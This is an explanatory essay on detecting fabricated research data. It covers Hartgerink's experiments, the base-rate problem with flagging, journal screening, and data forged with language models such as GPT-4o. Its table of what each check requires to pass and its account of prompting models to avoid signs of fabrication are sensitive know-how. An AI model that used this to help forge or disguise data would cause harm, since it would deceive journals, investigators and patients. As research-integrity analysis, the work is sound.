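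The test for similar standard deviations failed at first because the researchers had planned to pool the figures from all four studies, although guesses about a city's population vary by much larger numbers than guesses about a distance. One version of the test flagged nobody and the other flagged everybody. When they compared only men and women who had answered the same question after seeing the same number, the AUROC rose to 0.83. This version caught 9 of the 39 fabricated sets, or 23%, without a false alarm.

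That was the best result of 28 variance analyses, which combined 14 ways of grouping the figures with two ways of measuring their similarity. The researchers had preregistered only the grouping that pooled all the figures, meaning they published their plan to use it before seeing the results. The best of 28 results will usually overstate how well a method works. There was still a good reason to prefer this one, since there is no reason to expect figures that measure different things, such as miles and babies, to have the same spread. The thesis gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.85 for this AUROC, which is too narrow for 75 data sets. The usual formula gives roughly 0.73 to 0.92.

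The simplest check, which looked only at the size of the effect, did nearly as well. Participants exaggerated the anchoring effect, which Hartgerink measured as r, on a scale from 0 to 1 here. The median r was 0.89 in the fabricated data and 0.66 in the genuine data, which means the anchor accounted for about 79% and 44% of the variation. In each of the four studies, 54% to 67% of the fabricated effects were larger than the largest of the 36 genuine ones. The AUROC was only about 0.74 because the remaining fabricators invented effects of ordinary size. This analysis was not preregistered either.

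### Inventing 25 people

The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a printed word and ignore its meaning. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue than in red. Participants invented data for 25 people, giving each an average reaction time and a standard deviation for matching words and for mismatched words, 100 numbers in all. They earned €100 and could take as long as they liked before an interview about their methods. The three best won another €100.

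The researchers first invited 80 Dutch and Flemish psychologists who had published on the Stroop task, but only two took part. They then wrote to 1,659 other people in psychology departments at Dutch universities and ended up with 28 fabricated sets. Few of the fabricators were therefore specialists in the effect they were faking, though a real fabricator often would be. The 21 genuine sets came from Many Labs 3, a later project of the same kind.

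| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First digits (Benford's law) | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Relationships between columns | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Last digits, relationships and standard deviations combined | 0.96 |
| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 |
| Standard deviations too similar | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means the fabricated data nearly always fitted Benford's law better than the genuine data. Nobody reacts within 50 milliseconds and few people take more than two seconds, so real average reaction times begin with only a few different digits. The invented averages were more scattered, so they fitted the law better. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen had predicted in their 2016 plan that Benford's law would not help with reaction times.

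The failure of the last-digit test surprised the researchers. At a cutoff of 0.05, it flagged at most 2 of the 28 fabricated sets, along with 2 of the 21 genuine ones. Each test had only 25 numbers, half the minimum that Hartgerink recommends, so the experiment was a hard test of the method. But more numbers might not have helped, because the last digits of all the invented figures combined were also close to evenly distributed.

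Fabricators had the most trouble reproducing the relationship between a person's average reaction time and its standard deviation. Slower people usually have more variable reaction times, and the AUROC for this relationship was 0.82 for matching words and 0.83 for mismatched ones. Fabricators did better at relating the same person's standard deviations for the two kinds of words (AUROC 0.55).

The people paid to fabricate data were worst at faking the size of the effect and the spread of the standard deviations. Only 3 of their 28 invented Stroop effects were within the range of the genuine ones. The similarity of the standard deviations perfectly separated the fabricated data from the genuine data, although Hartgerink and colleagues do not expect this to happen with every sample.

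The researchers had planned to test how similar the standard deviations were and to combine three kinds of test. After the first experiment they changed how they measured similarity, and they added the analysis of effect sizes later.

### Perfect ranking and useless p-values

An investigator who applied the usual significance thresholds to the perfect test would have accused all 21 honest laboratories along with the fabricators. The test's p-values were 0.006 or lower for all 49 data sets, genuine and fabricated, and those of the combined test were 0.003 or lower.

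The test assumes that all 25 people have the same underlying variability, but some people are steadier than others. The p-values were therefore wrong for everyone, but their ranking was still right. To use the ranking, investigators need genuine Stroop data as a reference for setting the cutoff.

Few research questions have 21 or 36 honest laboratories' results to compare with. The published literature is a poor substitute because journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be too large and a fabricator's exaggerated effect looks more normal. Hartgerink and colleagues recommend using large replication projects instead. In the second experiment, the researchers estimated the normal range for the relationships between columns from the genuine datasets, then tested how well those same datasets fitted it. This probably made the method look somewhat better than it would on new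 data.

Crone and Green describe a way to set an upper limit on believable effects when no reference data exist. In a "maximal positive control", researchers design a study to produce the biggest effect they can. For the tea experiment, they might let one group copy the words from the list while the other relied on memory. If a paper then reported that tea helped more than copying did, its result would be hard to believe. This method can expose only absurdly large effects, so it would not catch a fabricator who invented a moderate one.

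### Random number generators

People are poor at imitating chance, so fabricators who generate the noise with a computer should be harder to catch. The experiments give mixed evidence. In the first, 11 of the 39 participants said they had used a random number generator. The method hardly worked on their data, with an average AUROC for effect size of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for everyone else's. But in the second experiment, 19 of the 28 used a generator, and it made almost no difference (0.985 for users and 0.974 for the others).

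A generator adds realistic noise, but the user still has to choose the size of the effect and the typical spread, and someone who guesses badly will make these unrealistic. That could explain the second result, but both comparisons involve small groups of people who decided for themselves whether to use a generator, and the researchers had preregistered neither comparison.

The bonuses may not have motivated participants to try hard. With 36 rewards and three winners, the bonus in the first experiment was worth about $4 on average. The researchers also chose the winners with the planned combination of tests, whose AUROC was 0.58, so winning was close to random. Real fabricators may have a career at stake and years to practise, and they sometimes get advice from reviewers, as Schön did. But many of them, unlike the participants, do not expect anyone to test their data.

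Some psychologists objected that it was unethical to ask scientists to fabricate data. Hartgerink and colleagues answered that simulated fake data would be inadequate because nobody knew how real fabricators worked, and known cases were a biased sample. After participants had fabricated their data, the researchers reminded them that the profession condemns fabrication. They based this precaution on a 2008 paper by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely about how people avoid dishonesty. A later replication in many laboratories cast doubt on that paper's finding.

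### Tests on retracted papers and computer-made fakes

Another way to judge the methods is to try them on real retracted papers. Crone (2025) did this in a master's thesis, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, using 70 psychology papers retracted for fabrication or falsification and 366 control papers, which mostly came from the same journals and years and used similar methods.

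| Measure | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Means and standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Papers with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Test results with a minor error in the p-value | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Test results with an error that changed their significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |

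Only effect size separated the retracted papers from the controls in the expected direction by a useful margin. The retracted papers had fewer reporting errors, perhaps because their authors took care to avoid suspicion. This counts against using sloppy arithmetic as a sign of fraud. However, the comparison did not test GRIM fairly, because Crone often had to estimate group sizes by dividing the sample equally.

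Crone also compared the effect sizes in individual retracted papers with those in their controls. Of the 36 papers with enough data, 19 (53%) had significantly larger effects. Crone did not report how many honest papers would fail the same comparison, so it is unclear whether this result is better than the 23% in the anchoring experiment.

The result also depends on which fabricators got caught, because a method will do well on papers that people identified partly by using it. Most of the 70 papers came from social and personality psychology between 2005 and 2015. Many of the retracted papers in that field are Stapel's, and his large effects had counted as evidence against him.

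Other studies have reported higher accuracy, but on fakes that nobody designed to avoid detection. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) describes a computer program that learned to tell genuine genetic measurements of 100 tumors from 50 fake samples with almost perfect accuracy. It used the frequencies of digits, which had been useless for the Stroop data. Three simple algorithms had generated the fakes, so the result shows that a program can learn to recognize the output of those algorithms. It gives little indication of how the program would do against a person who changed methods.

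Hospitals in the same clinical trial follow the same protocol, so each one's data can be checked against the others'. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (2021) reviews a method for doing this by van den Bor and colleagues. In a trial where one hospital was known to have fabricated data, some versions of the method flagged that hospital every time while wrongly flagging only 2% of the rest. This is a strong result, but it comes from a single fabricator whose data happened to stand out.

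### Why most flagged studies could be honest

Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms if fabrication is rare. The best variance test in the anchoring experiment caught 9 of 39 fabricated data sets and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%, because a test with that rate would flag none of 36 genuine sets about 5% of the time (0.92³⁶ = 0.05).

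If journals applied this test to 10,000 studies, of which 200 (2%) were fabricated, it would catch 46 of the fabricated ones (23%) and miss 154. The number of honest studies it flagged would depend on its false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Honest studies flagged (of 9,800) | Fabricated studies flagged (of 200) | Share of flagged studies that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 46 | 82% |
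| 1% | 98 | 46 | 32% |
| 5% | 490 | 46 | 9% |
| 8% | 784 | 46 | 6% |

At an 8% false alarm rate, only about one flagged study in 18 is fabricated. The 36 genuine data sets are far too few to tell which row is right. Researchers would need to test about 3,000 genuine data sets without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%. If fabrication is rarer, at one study in 200, an 8% false alarm rate means that only about one flagged study in 70 is fabricated.

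Catching more fabricators does not solve the problem. Hartgerink works out a best case in which a test catches every fabricated study and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. At a base rate of 2%, only 29% of flagged studies are then fabricated, so about seven in ten accusations would be false. (The thesis says one in three, which appears to be a slip.)

Effect size does better than the variance test on the same arithmetic. Flagging any anchoring effect larger than all 36 genuine ones caught about 61% of the fabricated effects on average. A 37th honest laboratory has a 1 in 37 chance of getting the largest result, so the false alarm rate should be about 2.7%. Of 10,000 studies, this rule would flag 122 fabricated and 265 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged studies would be fabricated. The rule works only for an effect that dozens of laboratories have already measured.

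Passing the variance test is only weak evidence that a study is honest. If 200 of 10,000 studies are fabricated, a test with an 8% false alarm rate clears 9,016 honest studies and 154 fabricated ones, so passing lowers the chance that a study is fabricated from 2% to 1.7%.

The same test becomes much more useful when fabrication is common. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), 26% of the 153 trials for which the journal *Anaesthesia* had individual patients' data contained fabricated data. Among 100 trials with that rate of fabrication, a test that caught 23% of the fabricated trials and wrongly flagged 8% of the honest ones would flag about 6 of each, so about half of the flagged trials would be fabricated. This is why Hartgerink and colleagues consider the better tests worth using in misconduct investigations, where there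 is already another reason for suspicion.

### Screening whole journals

Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen were more optimistic about automatic screening when planning their research in 2016. They proposed to check about 30,000 psychology articles for too many high p-values, using results statcheck had already extracted, and to inspect the flagged articles by hand. They hoped this would lead to automatic screening tools. The p-value method then did no better than guessing in the anchoring experiment, and by 2019 they were arguing against widespread automatic use of any of the tests.

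In 2016, the journal *Anaesthesia* decided to run Carlisle's check for groups that are too similar or too different at baseline on every randomized trial it received. To show what would happen if all journals did this, Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 568 trials on any subject that appeared in PubMed during 18 days in February 2022. With a cutoff that should flag 10% of honest trials, the method flagged 149, or 26%.

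Klang and Olsson conclude that the excess indicates problems with randomization, but their own checks point to other possible explanations. In 32 of the flagged trials, the researchers might have confused standard errors with standard deviations. Correlation between a trial's characteristics can also inflate the share of trials flagged. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all of them reduced the share to 17%, and assuming 0.8 reduced it to 9%, no more than chance would produce. Nobody knows the true correlation for each trial, but 0.8 is surely too high for most.

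Most of the excess also would not help catch someone like Fujii, whose groups were too similar. After the correction for standard errors, 36 trials had groups that were too similar, when chance would produce about 28. The signal was clearer at a stricter cutoff, which 7 trials met when chance would produce fewer than one. But even these might reflect correlations between characteristics. Before any correction for standard errors, 9 trials met the stricter cutoff, and allowing for a correlation of only 0.2 reduced that to about 3.

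In *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, Barnett (2023) tried to automate the whole process, including reading the tables. In simulated trials with proper randomization, an older test based on p-values raised many false alarms when the data were rounded, skewed or recorded as percentages. Barnett's test did better. It estimates the probability that a trial's groups are too similar or too different, using percentages as well as averages. When Barnett applied it to ten trials by Yuhji Saitoh, an anesthesiologist whose work Carlisle had questioned, the probability was practically 1 from the first trial. The older test, using only averages, gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.09 once all ten trials were included.

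Barnett then applied the new method to 2,245 published trials. Some of the trials it flagged had strikingly similar groups, but others had reporting errors or unusual tables that the software misread. Barnett concluded that screening every submitted trial for fraud would be difficult, and that the method would be more useful for checking trials or authors already under suspicion.

A clean result can also mislead. Levayer and colleagues, in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* (2023), screened trials of spinal treatments and found no sign of widespread problems with randomization. They suggested that readers could generally assume that trials in the journals they had checked were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) rejects this inference. It argues that statistics can reveal that a publication is unreliable, but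 only an investigation can establish whether fraud is the reason. The calculation above supports the objection, because passing a test that misses most fabricators is only weak evidence that a trial is genuine.

A journal can respond to a flagged paper by asking for an explanation, without accusing anyone of fraud. An honest author with a rounding problem would spend an afternoon on it, and readers would get a more accurate paper. This is a good argument for checks that find errors of any kind. Screening works less well for finding fabricators, because editors would have to question hundreds of honest authors to reach a few dozen dishonest ones, and would still miss most fabricators.

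Asking for raw data may be more effective than another calculation. *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) describes how the journal editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested the data behind 41 manuscripts whose results looked suspiciously beautiful. Researchers withdrew 21 immediately, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or did not match the results. Some of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts may have come from honest but disorganized laboratories, and Miyakawa had chosen manuscripts that already looked doubtful.

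## Fabricators who know the tests

The psychologists in Hartgerink's experiments did not know which tests their data would face, but other fabricators can find out. The inventors of GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck published their methods, and Hartgerink put the variance and digit tests online as a free software package. Anyone who invents data can run many of these checks before submitting a paper and fix whatever they flag.

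### What it takes to pass

Some tests lose most of their value once fabricators learn about them, while others lose very little, depending on what a fabricator needs in order to pass.

| Check | What passing requires |
|---|---|
| First digits | Often nothing, because invented numbers tend to fit anyway |
| GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck | Statistics calculated from a full set of scores |
| Last digits, and groups that are too similar | A realistic amount of random variation |
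| Effect size | Knowing how large genuine effects are |
| Relationships between variables | Knowing how every variable goes with every other |
| Comparison with other data sets | A source that nobody else will find |
| Original records | Control over the people or companies that hold them |

The arithmetic checks are the easiest to pass, because a computer calculates the mean of 28 invented scores correctly whether or not the fabricator has heard of GRIM. Tests for excessive regularity are a little harder to pass, because many of Hartgerink's participants got the amount of variation wrong even with a random number generator. Once a test is published, later fabricators can learn from it to take more care over the variation.

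Relationships between variables remain hard to fake because a fabricator may know that someone will look for missing correlations without knowing which ones, or how strong they should be. In the T-shirt study by Smeesters, participants priced two nearly identical shirts. Simonsohn found that people who offered more for one shirt offered less for the other, with a correlation of −0.67. When he ran the study himself, the correlation was 0.80. His participants also differed in their liking for round prices, so someone who gave a multiple of $5 for one shirt tended to do the same for the other (a correlation of 0.62). In Smeesters's data that correlation was −0.04. Even a fabricator who remembered to make the two prices rise together might not have thought of the rounding. Longer questionnaires have many more relationships to get right, since 20 answers form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

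Records in other hands also stay costly, because knowing that investigators will call a survey company doesn't change what its staff will tell them.

### The fabricator has to commit first

Readers can check a paper with tests devised after it was published. In 2019, for instance, Simonsohn introduced a test that counts how often exact values repeat in a data set. Readers could apply it to any data file already posted online, and anyone who had fabricated one could no longer adjust the repeats.

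Readers may also use data for purposes that a fabricator had little reason to expect. In 2013 Simonsohn needed data on variables that were as different from one another as possible, so he downloaded ten data sets that the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* had posted. One came from a paper in which people estimated the sizes of coins. Data Colada reported that participants' ratings of shame and embarrassment had a correlation of −0.27, and their ratings of fear and anxiety −0.01, although people who feel one emotion in either pair usually feel the other. The coin estimates were also strange. When sorted, the answers of the 25 people in one experiment were identical to those of the 24 in another, except that the second set lacked one 5. The journal retracted the paper.

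The detector's advantage grows with each test the fabricator has not prepared for. If each of these tests independently has a 10% chance of exposing the data, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% after ten tests, 12% after twenty and 0.5% after fifty. Real tests overlap, so the true decline is slower. A fabricator who copied genuine rows passes every test of relationships at once. Most papers also never face even one such test.

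Choosing tests afterwards can also mislead the inquirer. If twenty independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of honest data sets, about 64% of honest data sets will fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A suspicion that comes from such a search needs support from evidence the search did not use. For the deadlines study, that evidence was the 2001 draft, which confirmed the changes to the grades and which Data Colada had not used to find them.

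### When there is no record to test

This advantage depends on the fabricator having committed to detailed data. The published results of Smeesters's general knowledge experiment consisted of twelve means and twelve standard deviations. A fabricator who publishes only summary figures like these can invent the raw data if someone asks for them ten years later, taking into account every test published in the meantime.

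An even simpler option for a fabricator is to say that the data are gone. Simonsohn asked researchers for data, sometimes out of suspicion and sometimes only to build comparisons, and they most often replied that the data no longer existed. They cited failed hard disks, stolen laptops and corrupted spreadsheets. Much of this was probably true, which makes the same excuse believable when a fabricator uses it.

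A fabricator might also commit to a detailed record that has nothing wrong with it. If a computer draws the data from a model that contains all the relationships found in genuine data, the results will pass tests of those relationships. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a critique of scientific data written by language models, holds that such a match is necessary for authenticity but cannot prove it. Countless data sets share the same averages and correlations, and only a tiny fraction of them could have come from a real measurement that obeyed the laws of physics. A physicist can therefore also check whether the data obey those laws at every point on the curve, as data from a real device must. Psychologists have no comparably precise law for how much people like T-shirts, so a fabricator with a good simulation would be much safer in their field.

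### Data forged with language models

Until recently, building a good simulation took statistical skill. In November 2023 a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that a language model could do some of the work. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes how the group had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, invent a trial comparing two corneal transplant operations for keratoconus, an eye disease. The 300 imaginary patients did better after one of the operations. A real trial of 77 people in 2010 had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

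*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the file. Some patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye test results from before surgery did not correlate with those from afterwards. Another researcher, Wjst, listed more faults in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, surgeons had performed routine operations at weekends, and visual acuity took only five values. But Wjst would not have expected a strong correlation between acuity before and after surgery, so two competent examiners can disagree about whether a missing correlation is suspicious. Only genuine data on the same operation could settle the question.

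Wjst concluded that making a credible data set was much harder than *Nature*'s coverage had suggested. An interviewee told Medical Technology in December 2023 that the faults were not very reassuring, because a forger who found them could ask the software to fix them.

Wjst and the Italian group then tested this together in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, invent 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies and examined them for signs of fabrication. They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding those signs, generated 12 more data sets and repeated the examination.

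| | Before the instructions | After the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that found a sign of fabrication | 103 of 304 (33.9%) | 14 of 304 (4.6%) |

Four of the 12 improved data sets passed as authentic. The others still had faults, such as suspiciously shaped distributions. This is the most direct evidence on what happens when a forger knows the tests, and it shows the risk of relying on a fixed list of them. It is weaker evidence on the investigator's advantage of coming later, because the researchers judged the second batch by the tests they had just told the software to pass. Nobody knows how many of the four would pass a test the software had not been told about.

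One experiment bears on that question, although its purpose was honest. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether researchers could prepare their analyses on invented patients while they waited for access to real ones. They gave three language models the averages and spreads of 12 variables from the records of 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures. They gave the models no correlations, but asked for plausible relationships within each patient. Each model produced 1,000 patients in a single attempt.

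| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the means, in standard deviations | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in 36 correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Gemini reproduced the averages almost perfectly, but its correlations were about as far off as the other two models'. Momosaki and colleagues also used each set of invented patients to build a formula for predicting how independent a patient would be on leaving hospital, then tested the formulas on the real patients. A formula built from real data explained 26% of the variation. Those built from the GPT and Gemini patients explained 17% and 15%, and the one built from Claude's did worse than guessing the average for everyone.

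Some errors were visible only across two or three columns. In Claude's data, 24 patients had received more rehabilitation than their days in hospital allowed, even under a generous limit. In GPT's, 44 patients had an unusual combination of fracture and operation that did not occur in the real sample. The real records also support Wjst's suspicion of complete files, since 11,713 of 23,843 eligible admissions lacked at least one of the 12 variables.

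The models had one attempt and no feedback, and nobody was trying to fool an examiner. A forger who had genuine data on the same question could have supplied the correlations too. The experiment therefore shows that relationships between variables still come out wrong when nobody specifies them, but leaves open whether software could get them right.

### Detectors that go out of date

Another approach is to train a program to recognize forged results. Huang, Peng and Qu did this in *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) with the results tables in computer science papers. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about experiments that never took place, and collected 1,012 human-written papers on similar topics. Their main clue was that the numbers in the forged tables were unusually hard for a language model to predict, compared with the headings and labels around them. The forged numbers were also tidier, with more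 repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily.

The program caught 93% of the papers by GPT-4o at a cutoff that wrongly flagged about 5% of the human papers. Huang and colleagues then tried it on 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, and it caught 22%, even though no one had tried to disguise them.

If 200 of 10,000 papers were forgeries of the newer kind, the program would catch 44 of them and flag 529 honest papers, so about one in 13 flagged papers would be forged. Huang and colleagues recommend using it only to choose papers for closer reading.

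Readers without such a program do poorly. Three doctoral students in computer science who judged 50 of the tables had an AUROC of 0.66. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and were right 40% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

Even these figures may overstate how well detection works, because most experiments leave out a forger who learns from failure. *BadScientist* (2025) tests software that writes fabricated papers against software that reviews them. It assumes that the writing software has no information about the reviewer and gets no feedback, whereas a real author gets a referee's report.

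### Changing a few real values

A fabricator who has genuine data may not need to simulate any. Suppose 100 people drink tea and 100 drink water before the memory test. The tea drinkers recall 0.52 more words on average, and the standard deviation is 2.6, which gives a p-value of 0.16. If the fabricator adds three words to the scores of eight tea drinkers, the p-value falls to about 0.045 and the result becomes publishable.

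The other 192 scores are real, so almost nothing else changes. A correlation of 0.5 between sleep and recall will typically move by 0.01 or 0.02, while chance alone makes it vary by about 0.05 from one sample of 200 people to the next. Later statistical tests are unlikely to detect the alteration. Only someone who has the original word lists can see it.

The 13 changed grades in the deadlines study came to light because a fixed rule tied each final grade to its components. Most measurements have no such rule. Stapel, by his own account, began with changes of this size. Plümper and Neumayer, in *How ‘Tiny Shortcuts’ Are Poisoning Science*, quote his memoir's description of opening a data file, changing a 2 to a 4 and a 3 to a 5, and running the analysis again. He had earlier dropped participants who spoiled his results, and he regarded this as normal practice.

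### The case about tweaks

Plümper and Neumayer, two social scientists, think the most damaging kind of cheating leaves the data unaltered. Their article comes from their book *The Credibility Crisis in Science* (2026), which is about what they call tweaks. A tweaker tries several research designs or statistical models, picks one for its result, and doesn't report the others. An example is an experimenter who finds no significant effect with 50 participants, adds 50 more, and reports only the full sample. If the treatment does nothing, checking twice produces a significant result about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Plümper and Neumayer have no objection to the extra participants if the paper mentions the first result.

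They argue that tweaks may do more harm in total than fabrication because they are so much more common. According to *Replication Data for: The Credibility Crisis in Science* (2025), a summary published with the book's data, the usual ways of deterring, preventing and detecting fraud will not work on tweaks. Tweaked results pass every forensic test because the data are genuine. It is usually impossible to prove that a researcher chose a model for its result, so punishment is unlikely and deters few people. Widening the definition of fraud to include tweaks would make enforcement slower and more expensive.

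This is persuasive about detection in single papers, but their evidence that tweaking is widespread is less conclusive. They point out that replications usually find smaller effects than the original studies, whereas honest errors would fall in both directions. But journals' preference for striking results would produce the same pattern even if no author had tweaked anything.

Honest researchers can also get dramatically different results by making different defensible modelling choices, according to research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and reported by the University of Oxford. The researchers released software that shows how much a finding depends on such choices. It can reveal that a result is fragile, but a fragile result may come from someone who tweaked the analysis or from someone who made one reasonable choice and stopped.

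Plümper and Neumayer propose classifying data by how easily somebody could manipulate them and how likely others would be to notice. They also propose that editors and reviewers, rather than authors, choose the robustness tests, the alternative analyses that show whether a result holds up. Authors would then have to commit to a result before learning which other analyses it must pass, which would restore the advantage of coming second. The deadlines study shows a gap in this plan, because somebody altered its grades to satisfy a reviewer's request for an extra analysis. Reviewers' tests can expose a tweaker only if the author can no longer change the data by the time the request arrives.

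### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

Hartgerink favors publishing the tests used to detect fabricated data, even though forgers might learn from them. He treats this as a problem of dual use, meaning knowledge that can serve both good and harmful ends. Many people can use a published test to examine suspicious work, and he expects few to use it for evasion. He adds that secrecy would protect any fabricator who did find a way around a test, because fewer people could investigate the case. He accepts that publication may start a contest between fabricators and investigators.

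The experiment by Taloni and colleagues makes openness about the tests look riskier than it did when Hartgerink wrote in 2020. Evasion has also become easier, because a forger can now use software to pass a test without understanding how the test works.

There is still a good case for publishing the tests, mainly because a secret test is hard to trust. In the Imanishi-Kari case and in disputes over GRIM, others could find weaknesses in the accusers' analyses because they knew the method. An accused scientist cannot do this if the test is secret. An accuser would also eventually have to reveal the method to persuade anyone. Publication weakens a test only against future papers, and it lets many more people apply the test to papers already in print.

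Narrower kinds of secrecy have fewer drawbacks. Investigators can publish all their methods without announcing which ones they will use on a given paper, much as Hartgerink did with his participants. Someone who already has a copy of a file has a good reason not to mention it before asking the author for the original. Publishers also share warning signs through the STM Integrity Hub, which helps them catch paper mills, companies that sell fake papers. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* notes that only a limited share of the world's thousands of publishers take part.

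### Posting data and leaving them with someone else

Simonsohn proposes that journals require authors to post their raw data. The fabricator then has to commit to a full record on the day of publication, and a later hard disk failure can't remove it. Honest coauthors also benefit, because outsiders get a chance to notice tampering that the senior scientist missed. Simonsohn asks how many researchers would trust an assistant with a bag of uncounted $100 bills, although they trust assistants with data worth far more.

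Posting data is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* (2025) warns that software lets fraudsters supply an invented data set with a paper, and that most peer review does not check data quality. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability* (2025) describes an attempt to write a master's thesis with ChatGPT, in which inventing the research data proved "surprisingly easy", although close readers might notice that some distributions were unrealistic. A posted file therefore shows only that the author has committed to a particular set of data, and it should earn more trust as people examine it and find nothing wrong.

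Public data can also help forgers directly. Some of Hartgerink's participants based their fabrications on genuine data posted by the Many Labs project, believing this would make the fabrications harder to detect. He did not test that belief, but the detection methods did well on the participants as a whole. Investigators can use the same data to learn what genuine results look like. Copying from a public source is also risky because anyone can find the original, as LaCour's case showed.

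Posting data at publication still leaves the author alone with them for months or years. Giving them to a third party earlier closes much of that gap. If the MIT grades had gone to an archive when the authors first submitted their paper, anyone could have seen that 13 of them changed after the reviews came back. An early record also exposes some tweaks. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites the COMPare project, which checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. On average, the researchers had added 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying so, which no test of the patients' data could have found.

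An archive guarantees only that a file has not changed since it arrived. If someone fills in an online survey 200 times, or puts a false label on a sample before the machine measures it, the archive will preserve the false data. But a forger who does this has to decide on the false data before seeing any results or hearing from a reviewer, and must also make sure that the survey company's logs or the instrument's own files don't reveal the fraud.

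## Telling intent from error

An archive can show that somebody changed a number, and sometimes when, but not why. The person may have corrected a mistake, made one, or wanted a better result. Institutions need a way to tell error from falsification, because an error usually calls for a correction and falsification can end a career.

### The federal standard

The main American rule on misconduct in biomedical and behavioral research applies to institutions that seek or receive Public Health Service funding. Under the eCFR text as of August 2026, to find misconduct an institution must show that the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. Honest error does not count as misconduct.

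The government revised the rule in 2024, and institutions have had to comply with the new version since January 1, 2026, according to *Implementing the Final Rule* (2025), a guide from the Office of Research Integrity. The 2005 version used the same three words for a person's state of mind but did not define them. The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026) explains the new definitions.

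| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intentionally | With the aim of carrying out the act |
| Knowingly | With awareness of the act |
| Recklessly | With indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism |

Intent, in this sense, is about the act and not the reason for it. An experimenter who means to type 18 over an 8 acts intentionally, whether to win a promotion or to defend a theory they sincerely believe. Schön, for example, told Beasley and colleagues that his substitutions gave a more convincing picture of behavior he had really observed. Under the current definitions, this explanation would amount to admitting intent.

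To prove recklessness, an institution must show that the person knew of a risk and was indifferent to it, not just that a careful scientist would have checked the data. A professor who publishes an assistant's numbers without looking at them has been careless. If two students had already warned the professor that the numbers looked invented, publishing them would probably be reckless. An institution that finds recklessness cannot also find that the person acted knowingly or intentionally.

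Schön's case shows why intent can be hard to tell from error. Where he said he might have mixed up whole data sets by mistake, the committee concluded that he had shown at least reckless disregard for the data, which left open whether he had acted knowingly.

The institution has the burden of proof, and the rule limits what it can infer from missing records. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the person did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to hand over records is evidence if the person claims to have them. Neither provision covers a scientist who says that a hard disk failed years before anyone complained, an excuse Simonsohn often heard. The rule also has a six-year limit, with exceptions for risks to public health and for authors who have since reused or cited the questioned work for their own benefit. A study as old as the 2002 one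 on deadlines would fall outside the limit unless an exception applied.

### Which way the changes point

Investigators rarely get a confession. The Office of Research Integrity suggests looking for evidence of intent in emails, computer files, interviews and successive drafts. The false numbers can also contain such evidence, because typing errors should hurt a hypothesis about as often as they help it, while someone who alters data to get a result will make changes that help. The office's guidance on honest error therefore recommends checking whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis.

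The grades in the deadlines study allow a simple calculation. Somebody had changed 13 final grades in the section where students chose their own deadlines, and the paper reported that students who spread out their deadlines did better than those who did not. According to Uri and colleagues at Data Colada, the changes fell as follows:

| | Grade raised | Grade lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Student spread out the deadlines | 5 | 0 |
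| Student did not | 1 | 7 |

Twelve of the 13 changes favored the hypothesis. If each change had helped or hurt it at random, like a coin toss, all 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences would be equally likely. All 13 changes help in one of these sequences, and exactly 12 help in 13 of them, so the probability of 12 or more is 14/8,192, or about 0.0017.

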